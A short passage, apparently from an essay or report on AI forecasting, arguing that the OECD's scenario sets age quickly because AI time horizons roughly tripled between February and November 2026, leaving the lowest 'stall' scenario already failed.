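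The scenario sets also go out of date quickly. By November 2026, the best AI systems had time horizons roughly three times as long as those of the best systems in February, and they had settled mathematical problems that had been open for more than a century. The lowest of the OECD's four scenarios, a stall at the level of early 2026, had therefore failed with more than three years left in the forecast period.
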